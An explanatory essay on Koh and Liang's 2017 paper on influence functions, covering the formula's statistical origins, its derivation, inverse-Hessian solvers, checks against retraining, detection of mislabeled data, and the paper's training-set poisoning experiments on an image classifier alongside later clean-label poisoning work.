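# Koh and Liang's "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" (2017)

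## The question the paper asked and the formula it revived

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang of Stanford University, is a machine-learning paper on how to trace a model's prediction back to the training examples behind it. Its main tool is the influence function, a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed such formulas in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to find troublesome data points in small regression problems. Koh and Liang applied them to image classifiers, spam filters and hospital records. The paper won a best paper award at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and much of the later research on attributing model behavior to training data builds on it.

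Most work on explaining predictions at the time took the trained model as given. Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed in 2016 to fit a simple model that mimics the complicated one near a single input. Other researchers altered the input slightly and observed how the output changed. These methods can show which parts of a photograph a classifier relied on when it labeled the photograph "dog", but not how it came to rely on them. Because a model's parameters are learned from its training data, Koh and Liang looked to that data for an explanation. They asked how a prediction would differ if a given example had been left out of the training set or slightly altered.

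### Loss, gradient and curvature

A model's parameters, written θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs. The loss, L(z, θ), measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an example z, which consists of an input x and its correct label y. Training on n examples means searching for the value of θ, written θ̂, that minimizes the average loss over those examples.

The gradient of the loss, ∇L(z, θ), lists its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, so each example in effect pulls the parameters the opposite way. At θ̂ the pulls of all n examples cancel. Removing one example upsets this balance and shifts the minimum. How far it shifts depends on the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes its curvature. The same pull moves the minimum farther when the curvature is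 low.

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the two versions. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, takes a full training run for every example tested, which is infeasible for a large model. The influence function approximates the result without retraining.

### The statistical history

The shortcut works by replacing deletion with a very small change in weight. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), an internal memorandum at Bell Laboratories, began with the jackknife, which omits each observation in turn and uses the recomputed estimates to gauge variance and bias. Omitting an observation gives it a weight of zero. Jaeckel instead gave it "only slightly less weight than the others" and studied the limit as the reduction approached zero, which turns a difference between two fits into a derivative. One of his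 examples is a one-parameter version of the formula that Koh and Liang used 45 years later.

The German statistician Frank Hampel, a pioneer of robust statistics, gave the idea its general form in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). Robust statistics is the study of how estimates behave when data or assumptions are somewhat wrong. Hampel treated an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and took its first derivative. Koh and Liang mention Jaeckel but not Hampel, and trace the field mainly to R. Dennis Cook. A follow-up to their work, *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), credits both Hampel and Jaeckel.

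Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, defined a distance between the regression coefficients fitted with and without a given observation, and showed that it can be computed from the fit to the full data, without rerunning the regression for each observation. He gave two examples, one with thirteen observations and one relating US employment to six economic variables over the sixteen years from 1947 to 1962. In the employment data, 1956 had the largest standardized error, but removing 1951 changed the fit most, so a poorly fitted point is not necessarily an influential one.

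Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, extended the approach to groups of observations and tried it on data from a cloud-seeding experiment in Florida. Koh and Liang cite Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, for the "classic result" they build on. The datasets and models in this literature were tiny by later standards. Koh and Liang give the example of the 1980 paper, which used 24 observations and 10 parameters. With so little data, an analyst could compute exact solutions, and much of the theory concerned those solutions or the size of the error when an exact solution wasn't possible.

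Machine learning researchers had made some use of influence functions before 2017. Koh and Liang credit Christmann and Steinwart, Debruyne and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues with applying them to kernel methods, to study robustness or speed up cross-validation. The nearest precedent they knew of was a 2016 method by Wojnowicz and colleagues that approximated Cook's distance in large regressions to choose which training points a person should look at. That method covered generalized linear models, the family that includes linear and logistic regression, but not neural networks.

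### Deriving the formula

The derivation in the paper's appendix is short. Write R(θ) for the average training loss. Upweighting an example z by ε means adding a small extra multiple of its loss, which gives a new objective:

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Its minimum lies at some point θ̂(ε), which is just θ̂ when ε is zero. Removing z is upweighting by −1/n, because every example has weight 1/n in the average and the extra term then cancels it. (The remaining sum is still divided by n and not by n − 1, but rescaling an objective does not move its minimum.)

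At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

0 = ∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε))

This is exact, but it involves gradients at the unknown point θ̂(ε). Let Δ = θ̂(ε) − θ̂ be the shift to be found. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces each gradient at the new point with its value at θ̂ plus its rate of change times Δ:

0 ≈ [∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂)] + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)] Δ

Since θ̂ minimizes R, the term ∇R(θ̂) is zero. The term ε ∇²L(z, θ̂) Δ multiplies two small quantities together, so it is of order ε² and drops out as well. Solving what remains gives

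Δ ≈ −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂) ε

Dividing by ε and letting ε go to zero yields the influence of z on the parameters:

−H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient gives the example's pull on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that pull into how the minimum moves. Koh and Liang say the argument is "not fully rigorous" and refer readers to statistics textbooks for a careful version.

A shift in the parameters is seldom what anyone wants to know about. To get the effect on the loss at a test example z′, apply the chain rule, which multiplies the shift by the slope of the test loss:

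−∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This quantity is the rate at which the test loss rises as z gains weight, so a positive value means that z is harmful for that prediction and a negative value means that it is helpful. Multiplying it by −1/n estimates how the test loss would change if z were removed. The result is negative for a harmful example because removing it lowers the test loss.

The derivation needs each of its assumptions. The parameters had to sit exactly at a minimum, or ∇R(θ̂) would not have been zero. The loss had to be twice differentiable for H to exist. It also had to be strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point; Koh and Liang add that H is positive definite there, which guarantees that its inverse exists. Logistic regression with a little regularization (a penalty on large parameters) meets all of these conditions. A deep neural network generally does not,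 because its loss surface is not convex, engineers often stop training before it reaches any minimum, and some common components have kinks where no derivative exists. Inverting H also takes far too much computation at that size. The derivation is therefore a reason to try the formula on networks, but it doesn't guarantee that the formula works there.

### A worked example

A simple example has four data points, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a model with a single parameter θ and loss ½(z − θ)². The θ that minimizes the average loss is the mean, so θ̂ = 4. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so H = 1.

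The gradient of the loss for the 10 at θ̂ is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence on the parameter is +6. Multiplying by −1/4 gives a predicted shift of −1.5 when the 10 is removed. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2, and the prediction has the right sign but three quarters of the true size.

At θ̂ = 4, a test point at 2 has a loss of ½(2 − 4)² = 2, and the slope of that loss is also 2. The influence of the 10 on this test loss is −(2)(1)(−6) = 12, which is positive, so the 10 is harmful. Removing it is predicted to change the test loss by −12/4 = −3. The true change is −2, because the new mean falls exactly on the test point and the loss drops to zero. The predicted change would leave a loss of −1, but squared error can't be negative.

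The formula makes two approximations, and their errors run in opposite directions. It understates how far θ moves, and it treats the test loss as a straight line when it is a parabola that flattens out near its minimum. With the correct shift of −2, the straight line would have predicted a fall of 4 in the test loss.

Upweighting the 10 by ε moves the minimum by exactly 6ε/(1 + ε), whereas the formula gives 6ε. The two nearly agree when ε is near zero, but removing one point out of four means ε = −1/4, which is not near zero. The approximation is better in a larger dataset. With a hundred copies of each number, the mean is still 4, and the formula predicts that removing a single 10 shifts it by −6/400 = −0.01500. The true shift is −6/399, or about −0.01504. The predicted change in the test loss is −0.03000, and the true change is about −0.02996. Jaeckel's Taylor series explains the improvement.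 On removal, its first term is of order 1/n and the next is of order 1/n², so the error shrinks faster than the effect as n grows.

The estimated shift is missing a factor because the derivation dropped the term ε ∇²L(z, θ̂) Δ. Removing an example removes both its gradient and its curvature from the total loss, and the dropped term accounts for the curvature. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) restores it. For generalized linear models, this means dividing the usual estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, roughly the fraction of the curvature that it supplies in its own direction. In the four-number example, h is 1/4, so the corrected estimate is −1.5 divided by 3/4, or −2, which is the right answer. Cook's 1977 algebra already included this correction for ordinary linear regression.

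Leverage also shows that "large n" has to mean large compared with the number of parameters, p. In an ordinary linear regression the leverages add up to p, so the average leverage is p/n. With 10,000 examples, the correction is negligible for 10 parameters but a factor of about two for 5,000. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, makes the same distinction more generally. When n grows and p stays fixed, the effect of deleting a point converges to the influence function and depends on that point alone. This convergence fails when n and p grow together, and the effect of one point then depends on all the others.

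### Influence is not similarity

A cheaper way to find the training examples "behind" a prediction is to look for those that most resemble the test input. If all inputs have the same length as vectors, the nearest neighbors of x′ are the examples x with the largest inner product x · x′. Koh and Liang used logistic regression to show how influence differs from this. Let the labels y be −1 or +1, and let σ be the function that turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. The influence of a training example (x, y) on the loss at a test example (x′, y′) is then

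−y′y · σ(−y′θ̂ᵀx′) · σ(−yθ̂ᵀx) · x′ᵀH⁻¹x

The formula still ends with the inner product, but now has H⁻¹ between the two inputs. The factor σ(−yθ̂ᵀx) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label on the training example. If the model is 99% sure of the right label, this factor is 0.01, and the example has almost no influence, however closely it resembles the test input. If the model gives the right label only a 10% chance, the factor is 0.9. Examples with high loss therefore have much more influence, and outliers can dominate the fit.

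Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If an example pulls the parameters in a direction along which the rest of the data vary a great deal, the fit barely shifts, because moving that way would raise the loss on many other examples. The same pull in a direction of little variation shifts the fit more. The inverse Hessian can therefore make two similar examples harmful to each other. For example, in two-pixel images whose pixels nearly always darken together, H might have 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 off it. The images (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) look mildly alike, with an inner product of 0.4, but with H⁻¹ in between, the product is about −2.8. The two images deviate from the usual pattern in opposite ways, so if they carry the same label, each is harmful to the other.

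Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For a test image of a 7, they compared the full formula with versions that lacked the training-loss factor, H⁻¹, or both. They did not check these versions against retraining, so the comparison shows only that the terms make a large difference. Without the training-loss factor, many examples with almost no influence appeared to have a lot. Without H⁻¹, every 7 in the training set came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so no two images can have a negative inner product. According to the full formula, many of the harmful images were 7s. The paper prints one that is, by the model's measure, so unlike the test image that including it in the training set lowers the probability the model gives to the test image being a 7.

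## Computing influence and checking it against retraining

The influence formula contains H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, which nobody can compute directly for a large network. With n training examples and p parameters, forming and inverting the Hessian takes O(np² + p³) operations. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 6 × 10¹⁴ entries and fill 2.5 million gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Finding the most influential examples also requires evaluating the formula for every training example, so the calculation involving H⁻¹ must not be repeated for each one.

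### Avoiding the matrix

Koh and Liang avoid the repetition by multiplying in a convenient order. In the formula −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂), only the last factor depends on the training example z. They therefore compute the rest once for each test example:

s_test = H⁻¹ ∇L(z_test, θ̂)

The influence of any training example z is then the dot product −s_test · ∇L(z, θ̂). Scoring the whole training set takes one gradient per example, about as much work as a single pass of training. Reusing s_test is not possible when measuring each training example's influence on its own loss, as in the search for mislabeled data, because every example then needs its own s_test.

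Computing s_test means solving the linear system Hs = v, where v is the test gradient. Iterative methods can solve it without forming H, using only products of H with vectors.

Such a Hessian-vector product, Hv, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. One could estimate it by computing the gradient at two nearby points along v and dividing the difference by the distance. Barak Pearlmutter published an exact method in 1994. With modern software, the simplest way to get the same result is to compute the gradient, take its dot product with v, and differentiate that number. For the function θ₁²θ₂, for example, the gradient is (2θ₁θ₂, θ₁²). Its dot product with v = (1, 0) is 2θ₁θ₂, and the gradient of that is (2θ₂, 2θ₁), which is the first column of the Hessian. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, finds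 the gradient of a single number in a small multiple of the time it takes to compute the number. A Hessian-vector product for one example therefore takes about as long as an ordinary gradient, typically O(p) time, and needs memory for a few vectors of length p.

### Conjugate gradient and LiSSA

Koh and Liang tried two solvers built on this product. Conjugate gradient (CG) turns the linear system into a minimization problem, which is to find the vector t that minimizes

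½ tᵀHt − vᵀt

The gradient of this expression is Ht − v, so at the minimum Ht = v and t equals s_test. The expression has a minimum only if H is positive definite. Each CG step moves downhill in a direction that does not undo the progress made along earlier ones. In exact arithmetic, CG finishes after at most p iterations, and in practice far fewer give a good approximation.

The number of iterations conjugate gradients (CG) needs depends on the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the loss's curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number, κ. According to *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018), the error after K iterations of CG shrinks like (1 − 1/√κ)^K, and the error of a simple power series with K terms shrinks like (1 − 1/κ)^K. If κ is 10,000, reducing the error tenfold takes about 230 iterations of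 CG or 23,000 terms of the series.

The drawback of CG is that every iteration goes through all n training examples, at a cost of O(np). Koh and Liang therefore also used LiSSA, a method published in 2016 by Naman Agarwal, Brian Bullins and Elad Hazan, which relies on the slower series but looks at only one example per step. It rests on the matrix version of the geometric series, H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplied by v, the series becomes a recursion that starts from v:

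new estimate = v + (I − H) × old estimate

When H is the number 0.5 and v is 1, the correct answer is 1/0.5 = 2. The estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and each step halves the remaining error.

LiSSA replaces H at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example. These sampled Hessians average to H, so the estimate has the same expected value as if each step had used the full data. Individual runs are noisy, so Koh and Liang average the results of r runs of t steps each. The total running time is O(np + rtp), where rtp is for the recursion and np is for the dot products with all the training gradients. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan had covered only generalized linear models, in which the required products are easy to compute. Pearlmutter's method let Koh and Liang apply the recursion to neural networks.

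### Scaling and damping

The recursion converges only if the curvature lies between 0 and 2. If H is 3, the factor I − H is −2, and the estimates are 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11 instead of approaching the correct value, 1/3. Scaling the loss down fixes this without moving its minimum. Dividing the loss by 10 reduces H to 0.3, so the recursion approaches 3.33, and dividing that result by 10 gives 1/3.

Sampling makes the condition stricter. Suppose that one example in ten has a curvature of 5 and the rest have zero. The average is still 0.5, but each time the sample includes a curved example, the recursion multiplies its current error by −4, and individual runs swing more and more widely. Koh and Liang therefore require a bound on the Hessian of every example. Where they could not derive one, they tuned the scaling by trial until the series converged. They also suggest sampling a small batch at each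 step to improve stability, especially with non-convex models.

Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, replaced some of this trial and error with a rule. They showed that LiSSA is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent on the same quadratic expression that CG minimizes, with the scaling as its step size. The largest eigenvalue determines a safe step size, and the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest gives a minimum batch size. For ResNet-50, they estimated a largest eigenvalue of about 470 and recommended at least 5 examples per batch and 200 steps. For the smaller ResNet-18, they recommended a batch of 100. These settings are for strong damping (λ = 5).

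The recursion can also fail in the other direction, when the curvature is negative, as is common in neural networks that have not reached a minimum. If H is −0.5, the estimates are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and they keep growing. Scaling does not help because it leaves the curvature negative, and CG fails too because the quadratic has no minimum. Damping addresses this by adding a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal. With λ = 0.75, the damped curvature is 0.25 and the recursion settles at 4.

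Damping makes the system solvable by changing the problem, so an eigenvalue of −0.5 can get an inverse of 4 instead of −2. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) showed that a damped estimate approximates retraining with an added penalty for moving away from the present parameters. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) list damping's departure from leave-one-out retraining among the theoretical reasons for doubting influence estimates in language models. Many later researchers replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but omits the curvature of the network itself. For the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues, but it can have zero eigenvalues, so it still needs some damping.

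Stopping LiSSA's recursion early also adds damping that the user did not ask for. Bae and colleagues point this out, citing an analysis in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022). With step size α and K steps, the result is close to what an exact solver would return with an extra damping of 1/(αK). At α = 1, a hundred terms of the series add up to 2.00 in a direction with curvature 0.5, which matches the true inverse. In a direction with curvature 0.01, they add up to only 63, while the true inverse is 100. Early stopping therefore shrinks the estimate in the directions of low curvature, where removing an example moves the parameters most.

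Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tested whether this matters by retraining small networks on random halves of the training data and measuring how well influence estimates predicted the ranking of the outcomes. The predictions got worse when they kept only the high-curvature part of each estimate, and improved as the solver slowly filled in the low-curvature directions. LiSSA was also hard to tune, with a best step size of 1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Their method, which first rescales the problem using an approximation of the curvature, usually converged within 200 iterations, while LiSSA can need thousands.

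CG works poorly with sampled data, so each iteration still needs a full pass over the data. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) compared solvers on random linear regressions in which the exact inverse was known. With a fixed number of iterations, both CG and the series lost accuracy rapidly as the number of parameters grew relative to the number of examples.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about curvature approximations that need no iterative solver. On small networks trained on 1,617 digit images, the more faithful approximations consistently gave better influence scores. Bae and colleagues, however, found that solver error accounted for little of the gap between influence estimates and retraining. They had run LiSSA for 5,000 to 10,000 steps with five repeats, after trying ten scalings,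 so their result applies to a carefully tuned solver.

### Comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang first checked the formula where its assumptions hold. They trained a logistic regression to recognize all ten digits in MNIST, with n = 55,000 images and p = 7,840 parameters, and picked an arbitrary test image that the model got wrong. They computed the influence of every training image on the loss at that test image and selected the 500 with the largest absolute values. For each of the 500, they retrained the model without that image and compared the actual change in test loss with the predicted change. When they ran CG to an exact solution, the two matched closely.

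LiSSA was also accurate with r = 10 repeats of t = 5,000 steps. This required 50,000 single-example Hessian-vector products, fewer than the 55,000 in one iteration of CG. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

The formula had selected the 500 images, which were less than 1% of the training set. The comparison shows that examples with a large predicted effect had a true effect of about that size, but it could not reveal examples with a large true effect that the formula had scored near zero. For a regularized logistic regression, the theory gives good reason to think such misses are rare. The other two checks also used only top-ranked examples, but on models for which the theory gives no such assurance.

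One experiment tested the formula on a loss with a kink. A linear support vector machine (SVM) gives each example a score s, which is positive when the classification is correct, and applies the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), which falls in a straight line to zero at s = 1 and stays at zero beyond that. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. Koh and Liang trained an SVM to tell 1s from 7s and set the derivatives at the kink to zero, and the formula considerably overestimated the effects of removing examples. Because the hinge contributes no curvature, the formula treats the gradient of each example's loss as constant, but for an example just short of the kink, the gradient drops to zero once a small change in the model's parameters moves its score past 1.

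They then kept the trained weights and replaced the hinge, for the influence calculation only, with a smooth curve:

t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t))

Here t is a smoothing parameter, and the curve approaches the hinge as t goes to zero. At t = 0.001 the two look identical in a plot, but the smooth one has a second derivative of 250 at s = 1, so it reflects how close each example is to the kink. For the 100 most influential training examples, the correlation between the predicted changes and the actual changes in the original hinge loss was R = 0.95. With heavier smoothing, at t = 0.1, it was still 0.91. Koh and Liang concluded that one can train a model with non-differentiable parts and smooth them afterward to calculate influence. Many neural networks have similar kinks in their activation functions, but the remaining check did not test this idea because its network used a smooth activation function,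 tanh.

That network was convolutional, the standard type for images at the time. It violated two other assumptions because its loss was not convex and it had not converged after 500,000 training iterations. Another 500,000 iterations, each using the full training set, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so Koh and Liang added damping of λ = 0.01 and solved for s_test with CG. They then removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn, each time continuing training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps. The predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of R = 0.86.

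An appendix to the paper explains why the estimate can be informative before convergence. At such a point the average gradient, g, is not zero, so the parameters would keep moving even if nobody changed the data. Koh and Liang consider a single Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. If z has an extra weight of ε, the step is

−[H + ε ∇²L(z)]⁻¹ [g + ε ∇L(z)]

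Near a minimum g is small, so they drop terms that multiply ε by g or by itself. This leaves

−H⁻¹g − ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

The first part is the movement that would have happened anyway, and it is the same for every training example. The second is ε times the usual influence. In a one-parameter model with H = 2 and g = 0.4, for example, the common part is −0.2. Removing one of 100 examples means ε = −0.01, which adds 0.015 if that example's gradient is 3 and subtracts 0.015 if it is −3. The influence formula omits the common part but correctly gives the difference between the two examples. A constant shift does not change a correlation, so correlation is a suitable measure here. The argument assumes that the parameters are already close to a minimum and that one Newton step resembles further training.

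The result is limited evidence about deep learning because the network was so small. To reduce the computation needed for repeated retraining, Koh and Liang used 10% of the MNIST training set and a model with 2,616 parameters, a third as many as their logistic regression and about one ten-thousandth as many as ResNet-50. They also started each retraining run from the trained weights, which made agreement with the formula more likely because the formula describes how the current minimum shifts. A network trained from scratch without the example could reach a different minimum. When Bae and colleagues tested larger networks, also trained on 10% of MNIST, by removing randomly chosen training examples, the estimates agreed poorly with retraining, whether it started from the trained weights or from scratch.

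## The experiments on mislabeled data and training-set attacks

Influence estimates can be useful even when they are poor predictions of the effect of retraining. For example, someone looking for labeling errors in a large dataset only needs a ranking that puts most of the errors near the top. Koh and Liang tried influence functions on that task, on a debugging problem in hospital data, and on training-set attacks, in which someone alters training data to make the trained model commit errors.

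### Self-influence and the spam experiment

To find labeling errors, Koh and Liang ranked training examples by self-influence, an estimate of how much the model's loss on an example would rise if the model were trained without it. This requires no test data, which they assumed the person cleaning the dataset would not have.

For logistic regression, putting the same example in both places of the influence formula gives

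−σ(−yθ̂ᵀx)² · xᵀH⁻¹x

Giving an example more weight never raises the loss on it, so the result is never positive and only its size matters. As before, σ(−yθ̂ᵀx) is the model's probability for the opposite of the recorded label, and xᵀH⁻¹x reflects the example's leverage.

Sorting examples by training loss ignores leverage, so it can miss errors that the model has learned to fit. Suppose that a mislabeled email contains several words that appear almost nowhere else. The model can fit the wrong label by adjusting its weights on those words without fitting other emails much worse, so the loss on this email is low. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 30% and the leverage term is 4,000, the self-influence has a size of 0.3² × 4,000 = 360. A mislabeled email made of common words might have a probability of 60% and a leverage term of 400, for a size of 0.6² × 400 = 144. Sorting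 by self-influence ranks the first email higher, even though its loss is lower. But leverage also raises the rank of correctly labeled emails that are unusual, so only an experiment can show which order works better.

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to classify spam from the words in each email, using the Enron1 dataset of 4,147 training and 1,035 test emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails, about 415, and simulated a reviewer who checks emails in a given order and corrects every flipped label. They measured how the share of flipped labels found and the test accuracy grew as the reviewer checked more emails. Over 40 repeats with different labels flipped, checking in order of self-influence beat checking in order of training loss or at random.

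The test was easy in some respects. The model was linear, so the influence formula was reliable, and the labels were flipped at random, so a mislabeled email usually had similar emails whose correct labels conflicted with its own. Koh and Liang mention that adversaries may corrupt spam labels, but they did not simulate this. If a spammer mislabeled hundreds of similar emails, removing any one of them would change little, because the others would still have the same wrong label.

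### Mislabeled data in neural networks

Bae and colleagues ran a similar test on a network with two hidden layers, trained on 10% of MNIST with random labels on a tenth of the images. They ranked the images using a modified form of retraining that keeps the network close to its current weights and predictions. Checking the first 20% of the images in this ranking uncovered over 80% of the mislabeled ones, and influence estimates closely matched the ranking. Their influence estimates had failed to predict the results of ordinary retraining on the same kind of network, so finding label errors does not seem to require predicting those results.

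Finding mislabeled examples may not depend on the Hessian either. TracIn (Pruthi and colleagues, 2020) takes the dot product of a training example's gradient and a test example's gradient at many points during training, multiplies each product by the learning rate and adds them up. An example's self-influence is then a weighted sum of its squared gradient lengths. In *f-INE* (2025), Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues mislabeled 20% of an MNIST training set and compared several methods. TracIn came within 0.05% of their method, which found 3.83% more of the errors on average than influence functions did.

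Results from other comparisons differ on how much the choice of method matters. *Integrated Influence* (2025) reports that all the attribution methods performed about equally well on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels flipped. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) presents a new method that outperformed TracIn and LiSSA-based influence at every noise level tested. Bae and colleagues used only a random order as their baseline, and the other comparisons were between attribution methods, so none of these results shows whether self-influence still beats sorting by training loss when the model is a neural network.

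The kind of error makes a larger difference. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025), Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides used TracIn to compare self-influence with three scores based on an example's effect on clean validation data. They tested image and tabular datasets, with models that included networks trained from scratch and pretrained vision models. Self-influence was the best of the four at finding random label errors, but it did worse when errors were rare and much worse when they were confined to one class. The weakest score added up an example's effects on all the validation data, so helpful and harmful effects canceled out.

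None of the four scores reliably found anomalous inputs. In one test, Myrtakis and colleagues added images from a different dataset to the training set and gave them all the same existing label. A pretrained network learned to classify these images with 100% accuracy, and the scores could not separate them from normal data. A likely reason is that the added images resembled one another, so the network could learn each one's label from the others. Poisoned examples often resemble one another too.

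An alternative to self-influence is to start from the model's mistakes. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flipped labels in MNIST and in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and averaged each training example's influence over all the test images the model got wrong. Most of the flipped MNIST examples had a strongly harmful average influence, and the flipped CheXpert examples tended to as well. This approach needs verified test labels.

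### Debugging the hospital model

Koh and Liang also traced a hospital model's mistakes to its training data. They trained a logistic regression on 127 features of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to the hospital within 30 days. Only 24 patients were under the age of 10, of whom 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the other 21, so 3 of the 4 remaining children were readmissions, and the resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficients didn't reveal the cause, because 14 features had larger ones than the indicator for being a child. Koh and Liang then picked a misclassified child at random and computed every training patient's influence on that prediction. The four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had been readmitted made the prediction worse, and the fourth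 made it better.

### The effect of changing a training input

The formulas so far describe giving an example more or less weight. Koh and Liang derived another for changing its input, for example by altering some pixels of a training image while keeping its label. Replacing x with x + δ amounts to removing the original example and adding the altered one, so the effect on the parameters is approximately the difference between two upweighting effects:

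−(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z_δ, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]

Here z_δ is the altered example. The change δ does not have to be small, because the formula approximates the effect of moving weight from the original example to z_δ. It can therefore also describe replacing a word or a label, although Koh and Liang did not test such attacks.

When the input is continuous and δ is small, the difference between the two gradients is approximately ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂) δ, where ∇ₓ∇L is a table of how each parameter's gradient changes with each input value. The chain rule then gives the effect on the loss at a test example z′:

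−(1/n) ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂) δ

The vector multiplying δ has one entry for each pixel of the training image. Each entry estimates how fast the test loss would rise if that pixel became brighter and the model were retrained.

In the earlier example with the data points 1, 2, 3 and 10, the gradient for a data point z is θ − z, which falls by 1 when z rises by 1. The slope of the loss at the test point 2 is 2, so the formula gives −(1/4)(2)(1)(−1) = 0.5. Changing the 10 to 10.1 should raise the test loss by 0.05. Retraining moves the mean from 4 to 4.025 and raises the test loss from 2 to about 2.0503.

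The formula can help with debugging because it shows which features of an influential example matter. For the four children in the hospital data, it identified the child indicator. The formula also shows which changes to a training example would do the most damage.

### The dog-versus-fish attack

Koh and Liang demonstrated the danger of training-set attacks on Inception v3, a large image classifier, which they adapted to tell dogs from fish. They used 900 training photographs of each from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They froze all layers but the top one, a common way to adapt a pretrained network to a new task. Training was then logistic regression on the features computed by the frozen layers, which avoided the non-convex loss of a full network.

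The original model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these 591, Koh and Liang tried to flip the prediction by making imperceptible changes to training images and retraining:

| Training images changed, out of 1,800 | Test images flipped, out of 591 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 335 (57%) |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | 590 (all but one) |

Each attack used its own altered training set and had a single target. In a separate test, Koh and Liang targeted 30 photographs of Koh's dog at once, and changing one training image flipped the model's predictions for 16 of them. They called a change imperceptible if it left the image's 8-bit representation the same, so the changes would be lost if someone saved the altered image at the usual 8 bits per color value.

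The training image used in the attack on images of Koh's dog showed both a dog and a fish. The model's confidence on it was 77%, the lowest for any training image, and the next lowest was 90%. Koh and Liang observe that ambiguous or mislabeled images make effective targets because their high loss gives them a lot of influence. The same property puts such images near the top of a self-influence ranking, so a person checking labels would tend to look at them early.

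They also observe that the attack changed the images' features in the network much more than their pixels. The altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the center of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the average distance when measured in the last layer of features before the output. A defender might detect the attack by examining the features, though Koh and Liang did not try this. They add that the attack pushes an example in a direction of low variance, where the model overfits, and they expect the attack to become harder with more training data.

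Koh and Liang acknowledge that their attack is mathematically equivalent to one that Biggio and colleagues published in 2012 against support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues derived theirs from the conditions that hold at the model's optimum, without reference to influence functions. Their attack on a classifier for two MNIST digits needed obvious changes to the training images. As far as Koh and Liang knew, theirs was the first demonstration that imperceptible changes to training data could be used to attack a highly accurate neural network.

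### Later attacks

A year later, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked the same network on the same task and succeeded on all 1,099 test images they tried. For each target, they added one correctly labeled image to the training set instead of altering an existing one. The added image looks like a normal member of one class but lies close to the target in the network's feature space. Their method does not use influence functions. The attack lowered overall test accuracy by only 0.2% on average, too little to reveal the attack.

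Shafahi and colleagues caution that a perfect success rate is not generally possible. They attribute theirs to training 2,048 top-layer weights on only 1,801 examples. With more weights than examples, the model can fit every training image, including the poisoned one. Koh and Liang's experiment had almost the same ratio of weights to examples, so its small training set probably also contributed to its high success rates.

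Training all the layers made the attack much harder. On a small network for CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues found that a single poisoned image did not move the boundary between the classes. Instead, training changed the earlier layers so that the poisoned image's features moved back among those of its own class. With about 50 poisoned images and further changes to the method, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time.

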